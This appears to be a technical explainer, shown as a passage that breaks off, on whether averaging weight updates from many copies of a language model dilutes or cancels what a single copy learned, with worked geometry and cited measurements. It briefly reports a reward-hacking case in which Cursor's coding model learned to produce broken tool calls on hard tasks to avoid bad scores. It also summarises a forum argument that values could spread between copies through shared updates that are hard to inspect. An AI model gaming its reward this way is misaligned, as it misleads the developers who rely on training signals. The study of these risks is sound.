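# Does averaging many copies' weight updates cancel or dilute what one copy has learned?

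## What does it mean to average the weight updates of many copies?

A large language model is a neural network, a program that turns input text into output text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program measures how wrong the model's predictions are on some examples (the loss). It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and moves each weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight update is the list of differences between the weights after many such steps and the weights before them.

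A company that offers such a model to the public runs many copies of it at once, all starting from the same weights. In most products those weights stay fixed during use, so whatever a copy works out in one conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless another system saves it as text.

Researchers in continual learning want models to go on learning after release. One option is to let every copy train on its own work and then average the weight updates into a single shared model. The difficulty is with lessons that few copies learned, where a lesson means a change in behaviour on some set of inputs, produced by a copy's weight update. Such a lesson may come from one copy among thousands. Nobody appears to have published a test of what averaging does to these lessons in a large fleet of deployed language-model agents, so most of the evidence comes from smaller systems whose designers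 averaged updates for other reasons.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure comes from mobile phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train models on typed messages and personal photos without collecting either at a data centre. Their algorithm, federated averaging, works in rounds. If each phone is a copy of the model, one round goes like this:

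1. A server sends the current shared weights to a group of copies.
2. Each copy trains on its own data for some number of steps and ends with slightly different weights.
3. Each copy subtracts the weights it received from the weights it now has, and returns the difference. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages these weight updates.
5. The server adds the average to the shared weights, and the next round starts from the result.

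Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, give the last two steps as a formula. For N copies, with w for the shared weights, Δᵢ for the update of copy i, and pᵢ for how much that copy counts:

w_new = w + (p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … + p_NΔ_N) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

If all copies count equally, the server divides each update by N. McMahan and colleagues instead set pᵢ to copy i's share of the training examples. A copy that supplied 1,000 of 10,000 examples then contributes a tenth of its update, regardless of how many copies took part in the round. Averaging the complete models gives the same result as adding the average update to w, because each model is w plus its own update.

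When the copies run on phones, the server works with whichever devices it can reach, typically less than 1% of them at any given time according to Wang and colleagues. A rare lesson has no effect on a round if the phone that holds it is absent. The server also has no reason to keep individual updates once it has applied them. This is a privacy advantage, as McMahan and colleagues note, but an engineer who later wanted to recover one phone's lesson would have to go back to that phone's data.

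### How long the copies train before the averaging

Step 2 leaves open how far each copy goes on its own, and a good deal depends on the answer.

Suppose each copy computes a single gradient at the shared weights and takes one step, and the server weights each copy's update by its number of examples. The loss on the pooled data is the average of the copies' losses, weighted the same way, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The averaged update is therefore exactly the same as the update from one training step on all the data. An example that occurs once in a thousand gets a thousandth of the weight in both cases, so dividing by N doesn't in itself dilute it more than ordinary training would.

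The equality breaks once copies take more than one local step, because after the first step each copy computes its gradients at different weights from the others. If gᵢ is copy i's gradient at the start, Hᵢ is its curvature (how the gradient changes as the weights move) and η is the step size, then the copy's update after two steps is approximately −2ηgᵢ + η²Hᵢgᵢ. When these updates are averaged, the second term contains the average of the products Hᵢgᵢ, whereas in pooled training it would contain the product of the averages. The two are equal if the copies' data are alike, but they generally differ if some copies have both unusual gradients and unusual curvature, as one would expect of copies doing different jobs.

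A model with a single weight makes the consequence easier to see. Let the weight start at 0, and let copy A's loss be 9(w − 1)² and copy B's loss be w². A's loss is lowest at 1, B's is lowest at 0, and A's is nine times as steep. Training on the pooled data ends at 0.9. If each copy instead trains until its own loss stops falling, A arrives at 1, B stays at 0, and the average is 0.5. Further rounds do not help, since A returns to 1 and B to 0 every time. Fewer local steps per round would bring the final value closer to 0.9. The average of two finished updates does not reflect how steep each loss was, so a lesson that mattered a great deal to one copy's loss and hardly at all to the others' can end up weaker than it would have from pooled data.

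Engineers accept this drawback because communication takes so much time and bandwidth. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication with local training than with one gradient per round. Wang and colleagues report, however, that theoretical analyses find an error term that grows with the number of local steps and is larger when the copies' data differ. They also concede that theory does not yet fully explain why the method works as well as it does in practice.

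Model merging is the extreme case, in which copies train to completion and are combined only once. It usually uses task vectors. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of the base model it started from, so it is a weight update. Because there is only one round, no later training on the same data can repair damage from the merge. Earlier theory that McMahan and colleagues cite showed that, for well-behaved (convex) losses and copies with similar data, a one-shot average is in the worst case no better than a model from a single copy.

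Their own experiment was more encouraging. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 examples and 240 training steps, and then measured the loss of mixtures of the two networks' weights. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. Copies of a deployed model start from the same weights by definition. But both networks were learning the same task from the same kind of data, so the result concerns what they had in common and is not evidence that a lesson learned by only one of them would survive averaging.

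### Dilution, cancellation and cross-talk

A toy example separates the things that can happen to a lesson. Three copies, A, B and C, start from a model with three weights, all at 0, and count equally. Each has done its own training and returns these updates:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | +0.60 | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| Copy B | +0.60 | −0.06 | +0.60 |
| Copy C | +0.60 | +0.03 | −0.60 |
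| Average | +0.60 | +0.19 | 0.00 |

All three copies learned the lesson on weight 1, so averaging preserves it at full strength. It belongs to the shared component of the updates, the part that points the same way in all or most copies.

Only A learned the lesson on weight 2, so it is part of A's idiosyncratic component. Averaging divides it by three, from 0.60 to 0.20. This dilutes the lesson, which keeps its direction but shrinks by a factor of N when only one of N copies learned it.

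The remaining 0.01 is cross-talk. B and C were learning things unrelated to A's lesson, but their training happened to change the same weight, and their changes added up to slightly less than zero. If those changes had been different, the total might have been 0.21.

B and C learned opposite changes to weight 3, so the average is zero. This is cancellation, where one copy's update removes what another copy learned. If C's update had been only −0.20, the average would have been 0.13, due to both partial cancellation and dilution.

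The distinction has a practical side. Multiplying the average by three brings A's lesson back to 0.57, nearly where it began, though it also drives the shared lesson up to 1.80, three times what any copy wanted. No multiplication brings back B's lesson, because three times zero is zero. Diluted lessons are at least in principle recoverable from the average, and fully cancelled ones are not. (Cleverer averaging rules than a single multiplier exist, and they come up later.)

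A real lesson involves many weights, so we treat it as a direction in the space of all the weights and measure how far the averaged update moves along that direction. The copy that learned the lesson contributes its own movement along that direction divided by N, the number of copies. The other copies contribute the sum of their movements, also divided by N. If their movements are consistently opposed to the lesson, the result is cancellation. If they scatter around zero for unrelated reasons, the result is cross-talk.

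Researchers often summarise the relation between two updates by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. This number is useful, but it can hide what happens to individual weights. In the table, B and C have a cosine similarity of almost exactly 0, yet they make the same change to weight 1 and opposite changes to weight 3. Averaging two updates can therefore cancel a particular lesson even when the updates look unrelated overall.

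### Who averages updates, and who pools data

Federated averaging was in use outside the laboratory by 2021. Wang and colleagues report that Google used federated learning in its phone keyboard to predict the next word, suggest emoji and discover new words, and that Apple used it in its keyboard and to recognise the phrase "Hey Siri". They also report uses among organisations that cannot show each other their records, including WeBank for detecting money laundering and a consortium for drug discovery. Such collaborations between organisations have from two to a few hundred participants, while training on phones can involve millions or more.

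In all these cases, the data cannot be moved. A developer that runs its model on its own servers usually doesn't have this problem, because the records of the copies' work already pass through its machines. Customer confidentiality may still prevent it from pooling those records. Otherwise, it can pool them and train one model on them, without averaging separately trained copies.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, does this in a cycle of about five hours, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current version of its coding model, turns users' responses into reward signals, calculates how to adjust all the weights, tests the result and releases it. In one comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and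 users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. This is much closer to averaging single gradients than to averaging copies that have been trained separately. Jackson and colleagues add that the signal is noisy and that progress takes large batches. Something that happened to one user is therefore unlikely to have much influence. The model can also learn the wrong lessons. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and the model learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls never earned a bad score.

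In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel generalises from such systems, arguing that every successful product that learns online has had to learn the same thing from millions of users. His example is Cursor's autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from all of them which edits people accept. A single session holds too little data for present training methods. Patel would like developers to distil each session back into the weights by training the base model to match the predictions it makes when the whole session is in its context. He expects users eventually to benefit from one another's sessions, but he does not say how a developer should combine thousands of distilled sessions when the model learned different things from each.

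The same gap appears in his November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever described deployment as a period of trial and error in which a capable learner learns a job. Patel added that instances doing different jobs might end up "amalgamating their learnings" into one model that can do all of them. Sutskever responded by discussing economic growth, and neither man proposed a mechanism for combining what the instances had learned.

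### Would deployed agents share weight updates at all?

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, argues that once agents learn on the job, communicating only through the text in front of them would be inefficient, so they will probably share a memory bank "or even the same weight updates". An early example is several coding agents reading one common notes file while working on the same task. The worry is that goals and values would spread between copies in the same way. According to the post, this is most dangerous when updates are hard to read and can move the model arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested.

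The post does not specify that weight updates are averaged, and the method of combining them matters to its argument. Every copy that reads a note in a shared memory bank gets the full note, but an equal average over a thousand copies shrinks a change in one copy's weights to a thousandth of its size, unless other copies have picked up the same change. Averaging would therefore slow the spread of both one copy's odd new value and its useful discoveries, but would not slow the spread of a value that most copies acquire independently.

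Other forum writers doubt that there will be one merged model and expect skills to pile up in separate layers, which a team could load or leave out depending on the job. A compromise would have a large common base of memories and skills, synchronised perhaps every few weeks, with smaller stores on top for particular projects and roles. The parts for this already exist. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights (an adapter), about the size of a short phone video. A lesson in its own adapter isn't diluted as long as nobody averages the adapters, but it reaches only the copies that load it.

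Published work on agents that learn from experience differs on whether to change the model's weights. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) changes them by storing records of agents' attempts and training on them repeatedly. On an adversarial test task, this carried over better to later tasks and led to less forgetting than leaving the lessons in the model's context. *Learning on the Job* (2026) keeps the weights frozen and puts lessons from feedback into external stores, which remained useful when given to a different model. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares learning in context with learning in weights and recommends studying the two together. The first two designs keep the experience itself, as training records or stored lessons that a developer can go back to, whereas averaging keeps only the combined weight changes that the copies' experiences produced.

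## How much of one copy's lesson is left after averaging?

We can use school geometry to calculate how much of a lesson remains in the combined weight changes if we know how long the copies' updates are and how their directions relate. The answer depends heavily on the directions. A lesson from one copy in a million is a hundred times as strong as the noise from the other copies under one assumption about the directions, but only a tenth as strong under another.

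### Splitting each update in two

Write the update of copy i as

Δᵢ = s + uᵢ

where s is the shared component and uᵢ is the idiosyncratic component of copy i. If N copies count equally, their average is

(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N = s + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / N

This generalizes the three-copy table to N copies. Averaging leaves s unchanged and shrinks copy 1's own component to u₁/N. Both results hold without any assumption about directions, but the combined size of the other terms in the bracket depends on one.

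The shared component s has to be the average that the developer would approach by adding more and more copies of the same kind. If s were the average of the N updates at hand, the idiosyncratic components would sum to zero by construction, leaving nothing to study. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) makes the same split for ordinary training. It treats the gradient from a batch of B examples as the true gradient over all the data plus noise whose variance falls as 1/B. The paper's aim is to find how many examples a developer should average before the noise stops mattering. But that noise includes whatever only one example can teach, so averaging enough copies to remove the noise would also remove a lesson that only one of them learned.

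### Why both 1/N and 1/√N appear

Suppose for now that every idiosyncratic component has length 1 and that they all stand at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, the squared length of their sum is 1 + 1 + … + 1 = N, so the sum has length √N. Dividing by N gives the length of the combined remainder in the average:

√N / N = 1/√N

If the updates from 10,000 copies are all at right angles to one another, each copy contributes a vector of length 1/10,000 to the average, and the average has length 1/100. That is a hundred times the length of any single contribution, but much less than the length of 1 that the average would have if the updates all pointed the same way.

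Sums of independent random numbers behave the same way. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) explain in their textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* that a sum of n independent terms with mean zero can be as large as order n but will very likely be of order √n. If a million coin flips are scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails, the total could reach a million but is typically around a thousand. By Hoeffding's inequality, which they also prove, the chance that the total is more than about 5,260 from zero is at most two in a million.

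Averaging N updates keeps 1/N of each copy's lesson, not 1/√N. Suppose an engineer averages 10,000 updates and the result is a hundredth as long as a typical update. Each copy has kept a ten-thousandth of what it learned, and nearly all of the remaining length comes from what other copies learned. The cosine similarity between the average and any one copy's update is 1/√N, or 0.01 here. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (Charles, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) reports that averaged updates shrank in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of copies.

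### Why random directions are nearly at right angles

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions that are exactly at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Picking directions at random is enough to find them.

To see why, we can take two random vectors of length 1 and turn the coordinate axes until the first vector lies along axis 1. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is then the first coordinate of the second vector. Because the second vector has length 1, the squares of its d coordinates sum to 1. It is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square has the same mean, 1/d. The cosine therefore has a typical size of 1/√d and is as likely to be negative as positive. Bandeira and colleagues use this argument to conclude that two random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal.

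The typical cosine between two random directions is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions, and 0.00001 in 10 billion dimensions, a plausible number of weights for a language model. Random directions being nearly perpendicular seems strange to anyone who pictures them in three dimensions, where they usually aren't.

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) made this precise in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. They showed that the difference between each angle and a right angle, in radians, multiplied by √d, follows a standard bell curve as the number of dimensions, d, grows. In 10 billion dimensions, about 95% of pairs are therefore within roughly a thousandth of a degree of a right angle. For a million random vectors, which form about 500 billion pairs, their formula gives a largest cosine of about 0.00007 in 10 billion dimensions and about 0.07 in 10,000. The most negative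 cosines are about the same size, so chance alone will not produce a copy whose update is close to the reverse of another's.

### The lesson against the cross-talk

Now suppose that copy 1 learned one lesson that no other copy learned, that u₁ is this lesson, and that the copies have no shared component (it comes back below). Along the direction of u₁, copy 1 moves by its full length of 1 and every other copy by its cosine with u₁, which we can call cᵢ. The lesson's strength in the average is therefore

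strength = (1/N) × (1 + c₂ + c₃ + … + c_N)

Each cosine has a typical size of 1/√d and a random sign. There are N − 1 of them, so by the coin-flip rule their sum has a typical size of √(N − 1) × 1/√d, or very nearly √(N/d). This gives

strength ≈ (1/N) × (1 ± √(N/d))

where ± marks one standard deviation. The 1 inside the bracket is the lesson and √(N/d) is the cross-talk, so the lesson exceeds the cross-talk by a factor of √(d/N).

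The rule for adding up the cosines requires them to be independent. If the other copies' directions are random and independent, the cosines are independent once the direction of u₁ is fixed. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) contains the stronger result that, for a fixed number of random vectors, the angles between all pairs become independent of one another as the dimension grows.

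The factor 1/N applies to both the lesson and the cross-talk, so multiplying the average by N enlarges both by the same factor. A developer can undo dilution this way only if d is well above N.

With a million copies, the lesson's share of the average is 0.000001, whatever the value of d. The table compares this share with the cross-talk for different values of d. The last column, calculated from the bell curve, gives the chance that the cross-talk opposes the lesson and outweighs it, so that the averaged update moves the model backwards along the lesson's direction.

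| Dimensions (d) | Typical cross-talk | Lesson ÷ cross-talk | Chance of moving backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.00000001 | 100 | practically none |
| 100 million | 0.0000001 | 10 | practically none |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 1 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 46% |

In the first row, which is close to the best case, the lesson is tiny but stands out clearly from everything else along its own direction. In the last row, the model is almost as likely to move away from the lesson as towards it.

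In the last row, no copy learned the contrary of the lesson, and the most opposed pair in the fleet had a cosine of about −0.07. The only problem is that a million updates had to share 10,000 directions. The combined remainder has the same length in every row, 1/√N or 0.001, and is spread over all the available directions. With 10 billion directions, very little of it falls in each one, but with only 10,000, the amount in each is ten times the size of the lesson.

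The same arithmetic appears in hyperdimensional computing, where programs store many items by adding up long random vectors. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) gives a ratio of the same form, the square root of the dimension over the number of stored items, and identifies cross-talk as the limiting factor once there is more than one item. To read out an item, these programs compare the sum with a list of known vectors and pick the best match. According to *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021), the capacity depends on the length of that list as well as on the dimension and the number of items. A server that averages updates has no such list, and the merged model runs directly on the sum. The theory can therefore be used to estimate the noise in a merged model, but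 its results on how accurately an item can be retrieved don't apply.

### Which number of dimensions counts

Whether a lesson falls in the first or last row of the table depends on d, the effective dimension, which is the number of independent directions that the updates use. The number of weights is only an upper limit on d.

There is some reason to expect the number of directions the copies' updates use to be smaller than the number of weights. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) starts from the known low-rank structure of gradients and shows that task vectors inherit it. The update to one layer is a table of numbers, and low rank means that a few simple patterns account for most of that table. But this result concerns one update at a time. A thousand copies could each use only ten directions and still use ten thousand between them, if no two copies shared any. The figure of 10,000 for a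 fleet of a million is an illustration, and nobody appears to have measured the real number.

It could be measured, though. For random directions in d dimensions, the mean squared cosine between two updates is 1/d. Turning this around gives a workable definition: the effective dimension is 1 divided by the mean squared cosine between the idiosyncratic components of different copies. If pairs typically have a cosine of 0.01 in either direction, the effective dimension is 10,000, regardless of how many weights the model has. (How similar real updates are is the subject of the next section.)

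A few shared directions can greatly lower the effective dimension, even when most of each update lies elsewhere. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights and 90% of each update's squared length is spread evenly over all the directions, while the other 10% is split evenly, with random signs, among the same 100 directions for every copy. The mean squared cosine between two copies' updates is then about 100 × (0.1/100)² = 0.0001, so the effective dimension is about 10,000.

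In such a fleet, how well a lesson survives averaging depends on how much of it lies in the crowded directions. With a million copies, the cross-talk is about 30 times the size of a lesson that lies wholly within those directions, and about a hundredth of the size of one that avoids them. A typical update, with a tenth of its squared length in the crowded part, has the ratio of 0.1 shown in the last row of the table. A single effective dimension for a whole fleet is therefore an average over lessons, and it could be badly wrong for an unusual one. A rare lesson might survive better than the average suggests if it changes weights that other lessons don't, but rarity doesn't guarantee this, because a copy may well store an unusual fact in the same weights as any other fact.

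### When the shared component takes over

The calculation so far left out the shared component. Let every complete update have length 1, and let ρ be the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of different copies. To find the squared length of the sum of N updates, multiply out the bracket. Each update paired with itself gives 1, which makes N in total, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different updates gives ρ on average. Dividing by N² gives the squared length of the average:

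(N + N(N − 1)ρ) / N² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Diversity*, use the same expansion to study how many gradients a developer can usefully process at once.

The first term, ρ, comes from the shared component, which has length √ρ and does not shrink as copies join. The second comes from the idiosyncratic components and falls as 1/N. The two are equal when

N = (1 − ρ)/ρ

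For a mean cosine of 0.1 this happens at 9 copies, for 0.01 at 99 and for 0.001 at 999, so a similarity that looks negligible between two copies can dominate the average of a few hundred. With a mean cosine of 0.01, the shared component is a tenth as long as each update, since √0.01 = 0.1.

This crossover point is what McCandlish and colleagues call the gradient noise scale, the total variance of the individual gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. With updates of length 1, the variance is 1 − ρ and the squared length is ρ. They found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude on eight tasks. Useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of examples for image recognition to millions for agents that played the video game Dota 2, so gradients from single examples must have very little in common. A copy that averages many examples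 before sending its update removes some of the noise, so reaching the crossover would take fewer copies than examples. They also found that the noise scale rises as the loss falls, which suggests that the crossover comes later for a model that is already well trained. All of this assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same data, which would not be true of copies doing different jobs.

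The shared component also adds cross-talk, which can be larger than the cross-talk from the idiosyncratic components. In the earlier example, with a million copies and 10 billion dimensions, the lesson was a hundred times as strong as the cross-talk. If ρ is 0.01 in that example, the shared component in the average has length 0.1. If its direction is random relative to the lesson, its cosine with the lesson is about 0.00001, positive or negative, so it moves the model about 0.000001 along the lesson's direction, which is as much as the lesson itself does. The ratio therefore falls from 100 to 1, even though any two copies' updates are still almost perpendicular.

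More generally, the cross-talk is the length of the whole averaged update divided by √d. Beyond the crossover, adding copies barely reduces the cross-talk, because the averaged update stops getting much shorter, but the lesson keeps shrinking as 1/N. The favourable first row of the table therefore requires both a large number of dimensions and copies that have almost nothing in common. Copies of one model that serve similar users probably do have something in common.

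### When copies push in opposite directions

The effect of outright opposition is simple to calculate. Suppose that k copies move the weights by 1 along some direction, m copies move them by 1 the opposite way, and the rest do not move them along it at all. The average then moves by

(k − m)/N

If 600 of 1,000 copies push the weights one way and 400 push them equally far the opposite way, the averaged update is 0.2 times the size of one copy's update. It moves the model toward what the majority learned and away from what the minority learned.

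With m = 0, the formula shows how much company a lesson needs. A lesson that k copies learned has strength k/N, while the cross-talk stays roughly as it was, so the ratio of the two becomes k√(d/N). In the worst row of the table, ten copies out of a million are enough to bring the lesson level with the cross-talk, and a hundred put it ahead by a factor of ten. (This again leaves out cross-talk from a shared component.)

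Even weak opposition from the other copies can cancel a lesson if it is consistent. Cross-talk grows slowly because its terms have random signs and mostly offset each other, so N small cosines add up to only √N times the size of one. If they all have the same sign, they add up to N times one. A lesson that one copy in a million learned will disappear completely if the other copies' updates have an average cosine of −0.000001 with it. That is a tenth of the size expected by chance between any two updates in 10 billion dimensions, so an engineer who compared the updates in pairs would see nothing unusual.

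This limits what near-orthogonality can guarantee. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) bounds cross-talk without assuming random vectors. It instead assumes incoherence, a limit on how similar any two stored vectors are. This is useful when the limit is tight, but if we know only that no cosine exceeds some value μ, the other copies' contributions could still sum to almost N × μ, and the √N in the calculation above would no longer apply.

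The mean cosine over a whole fleet is an even poorer guide to cancellation. A squared length cannot be negative, so ρ cannot be lower than −1/(N − 1). Suppose 1,000 copies form two equal groups whose updates are exact opposites. The cosine is 1 for every pair within a group and −1 for every pair across groups, so the mean is about −0.001. To two decimal places, 1,000 unrelated updates have the same mean cosine, but their average is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, times the length of a single update, while the average of the opposing updates is exactly zero.

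The length of the average distinguishes the two cases. Yin and colleagues define gradient diversity as the sum of the squared lengths of the gradients divided by the squared length of their sum. *GIFT* (2026), which applies the measure to pairs of training signals, states that it equals 1/n for n identical gradients, equals 1 for orthogonal gradients of any length, and exceeds 1 only when the inner products between different gradients sum to less than zero. A value above 1 is therefore evidence of net opposition. The gradients can still oppose each other on a particular lesson when the value is below 1, because agreement elsewhere in the updates can outweigh that opposition.

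### From the weights to the lesson's own inputs

Movement along u₁ is only a stand-in for what a developer cares about, which is how the merged model does on the inputs where the lesson applies. Let g be the gradient of the loss on those inputs, taken at the shared weights before the round. For a small change in the weights, the change in that loss is approximately the inner product of g with the averaged update, which means multiplying the two vectors weight by weight and adding up the results:

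change in loss ≈ (g·Δ₁ + g·Δ₂ + … + g·Δ_N) / N

This is the first term in the expansion that McCandlish and colleagues use to predict progress from one training step. A negative result means the merged model does better on those inputs.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and copy 1's update alone would lower the loss on its inputs by 0.8. After averaging, that update contributes a reduction of 0.0008. If each of the other copies' updates would change this loss by about 0.01 at random, up or down, their combined contribution is about √999 × 0.01/1,000, or 0.0003, in either direction. The merged model will typically reduce the loss by 0.0005 to 0.0011.

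The formula also shows that the direction that matters for these inputs is that of g, which need not be the direction in which copy 1 moved. The two are the same if copy 1 took one gradient step on those inputs only. After longer training, much of its update may not affect its performance on them. Two copies' updates may then look opposed without harming each other's lessons, or look unrelated even though one raises the loss on the other's inputs.

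### Assumptions that can fail

The calculations used updates of equal length. Real updates differ in length, and their contributions differ even more when the server weights copies by their number of examples, as in standard federated averaging. A longer update gives its lesson a larger share of the average, but it also adds more cross-talk to the other lessons. If one copy among a thousand returns an update 100 times as long as the others, the typical cross-talk on the other copies' lessons rises by a factor of about 3.3. Charles and colleagues saw a severe case when they trained a network to recognise handwritten characters, using step sizes tuned for 10 copies per round. No run failed with 10 copies, but with 800, four out of five runs had a round in which training accuracy fell by at least half, and the length of the averaged update rose sharply in those runs. They attribute the failures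 to copies whose data fitted the shared model badly, which a larger group is more likely to include. Capping the length of each update prevented the failures.

The most doubtful assumption is that the updates point in random directions. Copies of one model share an architecture and starting weights, and they often get similar work, so their updates probably aren't random. The calculations above show that a small departure from randomness can change the result, such as updates crowded into a hundred directions, a mean cosine of 0.01, or a consistent bias too small to notice in any one pair. The random case is best used as a baseline for comparing real updates.

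The loss-based calculations also assume small steps. Crisostomi proves for task vectors what the previous section's two-step calculation suggested. When each copy takes one gradient step per pass through its data, separate and joint training agree after the first pass, then differ by a curvature term that grows with the square of the step size. The proof does not cover the noisier optimisers, such as Adam, that developers generally use. His measurements suggest that the first pass still determines much of the update's direction. On a set of image-recognition tasks, the update after one pass had a cosine above 0.8 with the update after two passes and above 0.6 with the update after ten.

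The averaged update is usually much shorter than the individual ones, so the small-step approximation is more reliable for the merged model than for any single copy. But if a copy has trained for a long time, part of its improvement may come from curvature, and that part depends on the square of the update. When the server divides the update by N, that part shrinks by a factor of N², so the copy can lose more of its lesson than the factor of N suggests.

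## Are the updates of different copies nearly orthogonal in practice?

In most published measurements, the updates of different copies are close to orthogonal, but the evidence suggests that they don't behave like random directions. Most of the measurements come from engineers who wanted to know why adding copies helped less than they had hoped, and none come from a fleet of deployed agents.

### Forum posts split by author

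Charles and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, an older type of language model that processes one word at a time, to predict the next word in posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each copy got one author's posts. There were 342,477 authors, with an average of about 400 training examples each. In every round, a random group of copies trained once on each of their own examples.

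With 50 copies per round, the average cosine between two updates was almost zero. The averaged update also became shorter with more copies, in proportion to the inverse square root of their number. Charles and colleagues used the length for 50 copies to predict the lengths for other group sizes, and the predictions were very close after the first few rounds. They found similar results on their other tasks, including image recognition and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays.

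The average's length is a more sensitive measure of ρ, the mean cosine, than a plot of cosines near zero. In the formula for its squared length, ρ + (1 − ρ)/N, only the second term shrinks as the number of copies, N, grows. Under the inverse-square-root rule, the average becomes 4 times shorter between 50 and 800 copies. It would become only 3.1 times shorter if ρ were 0.001, and 1.6 times shorter if ρ were 0.01. If the close fit to the rule held over that whole range, ρ must have been below about 0.001.

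When each copy instead sent a single gradient, computed on all its examples at the shared weights, the average became only slightly shorter as the group grew, and its length varied a lot. By the same formula, ρ must have been large enough for the shared component to dominate. Charles and colleagues add that, unlike with an average of single gradients, it is unclear what an average of updates from longer training runs estimates.

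The contrast is probably due to how far each model had progressed. In 1,500 rounds, single-gradient averaging takes only 1,500 steps, so the model is still learning what it could learn from any author's posts, such as which words are common. With local training, the shared model takes many more steps and learns these things early, so each copy can then add mostly what is particular to its author. If this is right, the updates are nearly orthogonal partly because the shared model has already learned what the copies have in common. The same would apply to a deployed model, except when all its users begin to need something new.

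### Language models trained in several places

DiLoCo is a version of federated averaging for training one language model in several data centres with slow connections between them. In each round, each data centre, or worker, trains its own copy for tens or hundreds of steps. The server then averages the workers' updates and applies the result with momentum, a running average of earlier updates that helps keep the model moving in a similar direction.

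*DiLoCo* (2023) introduced the method on models with up to 400 million weights and compared two ways of dividing the text among eight workers. The workers' updates were much more alike when they drew random samples from the same text than when each worker got its own cluster of similar documents. Updates were less alike with eight clusters than with four. With clustered text, the length of the average again fell as the inverse square root of the number of workers, but there were at most 64 workers, so this result limits ρ less tightly than the forum experiment does. Longer local training, up to 1,000 steps, made the updates more alike. The suggested explanation is that the noise from individual batches of text averages out over many steps, leaving the direction that the workers share.

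*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reports the cosine between workers' updates for models from 35 million to 4 billion weights, mostly with two workers. The cosine started at about 0.1, was close to 0 for most of the training and ended at about −0.1. It was lower in larger models, and clearly higher in the first layer than in the others. The negative values appeared late, when the models were fluctuating more than improving. A mean this negative could not occur in a large fleet, because the mean pairwise cosine of N updates cannot be lower than −1/(N − 1), which allows −0.1 for at most 11 copies.

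These workers were all learning to predict the same kind of text, so a cosine near zero is no evidence that they had learned different things. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) splits each worker's update into the update its data would produce on average and noise that depends on which examples it drew. If all workers sample from the same data and start in the same state, the first part is identical for all of them, and their updates differ only in the noise.

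In a fleet of agents with different jobs, the part of each copy's update that the others don't share would contain both noise and what the copy learned from its job. The cosine between two copies' updates cannot separate them. An engineer could separate them by training one copy twice on its own kind of work, with fresh examples the second time. Whatever the two resulting updates share with each other, but not with the rest of the fleet, is what the copy learned from its work. Anything that appears in only one of the two is noise, and losing it in the average does no harm.

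The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects how similar the updates are. In *MT-DAO* (2025), each worker's update had a cosine above 0.95 with the average of all the workers' updates. This figure is not directly comparable with the others because the average includes each worker's own update, so even two orthogonal updates of equal length have a cosine of 0.71 with their average. But for updates of equal length, 0.95 implies a mean cosine of at least 0.8 between pairs of workers. *MT-DAO* attributes the agreement to a slow momentum, which averages gradients over many past steps and so keeps the workers' updates similar. Other optimisers in the same experiments produced much lower agreement. But slow momentum probably also means that what a worker has only just learned makes up a small part even of its own update.

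### Two agents trained by reinforcement learning

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) reports the measurement closest to the case of deployed agents. McClendon started from Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion weights, and trained two agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. One agent practised only on tasks of the lowest difficulty level and the other only on tasks one level higher. McClendon trained each agent for about ten iterations, using low-rank adapters on 252 of the model's weight matrices.

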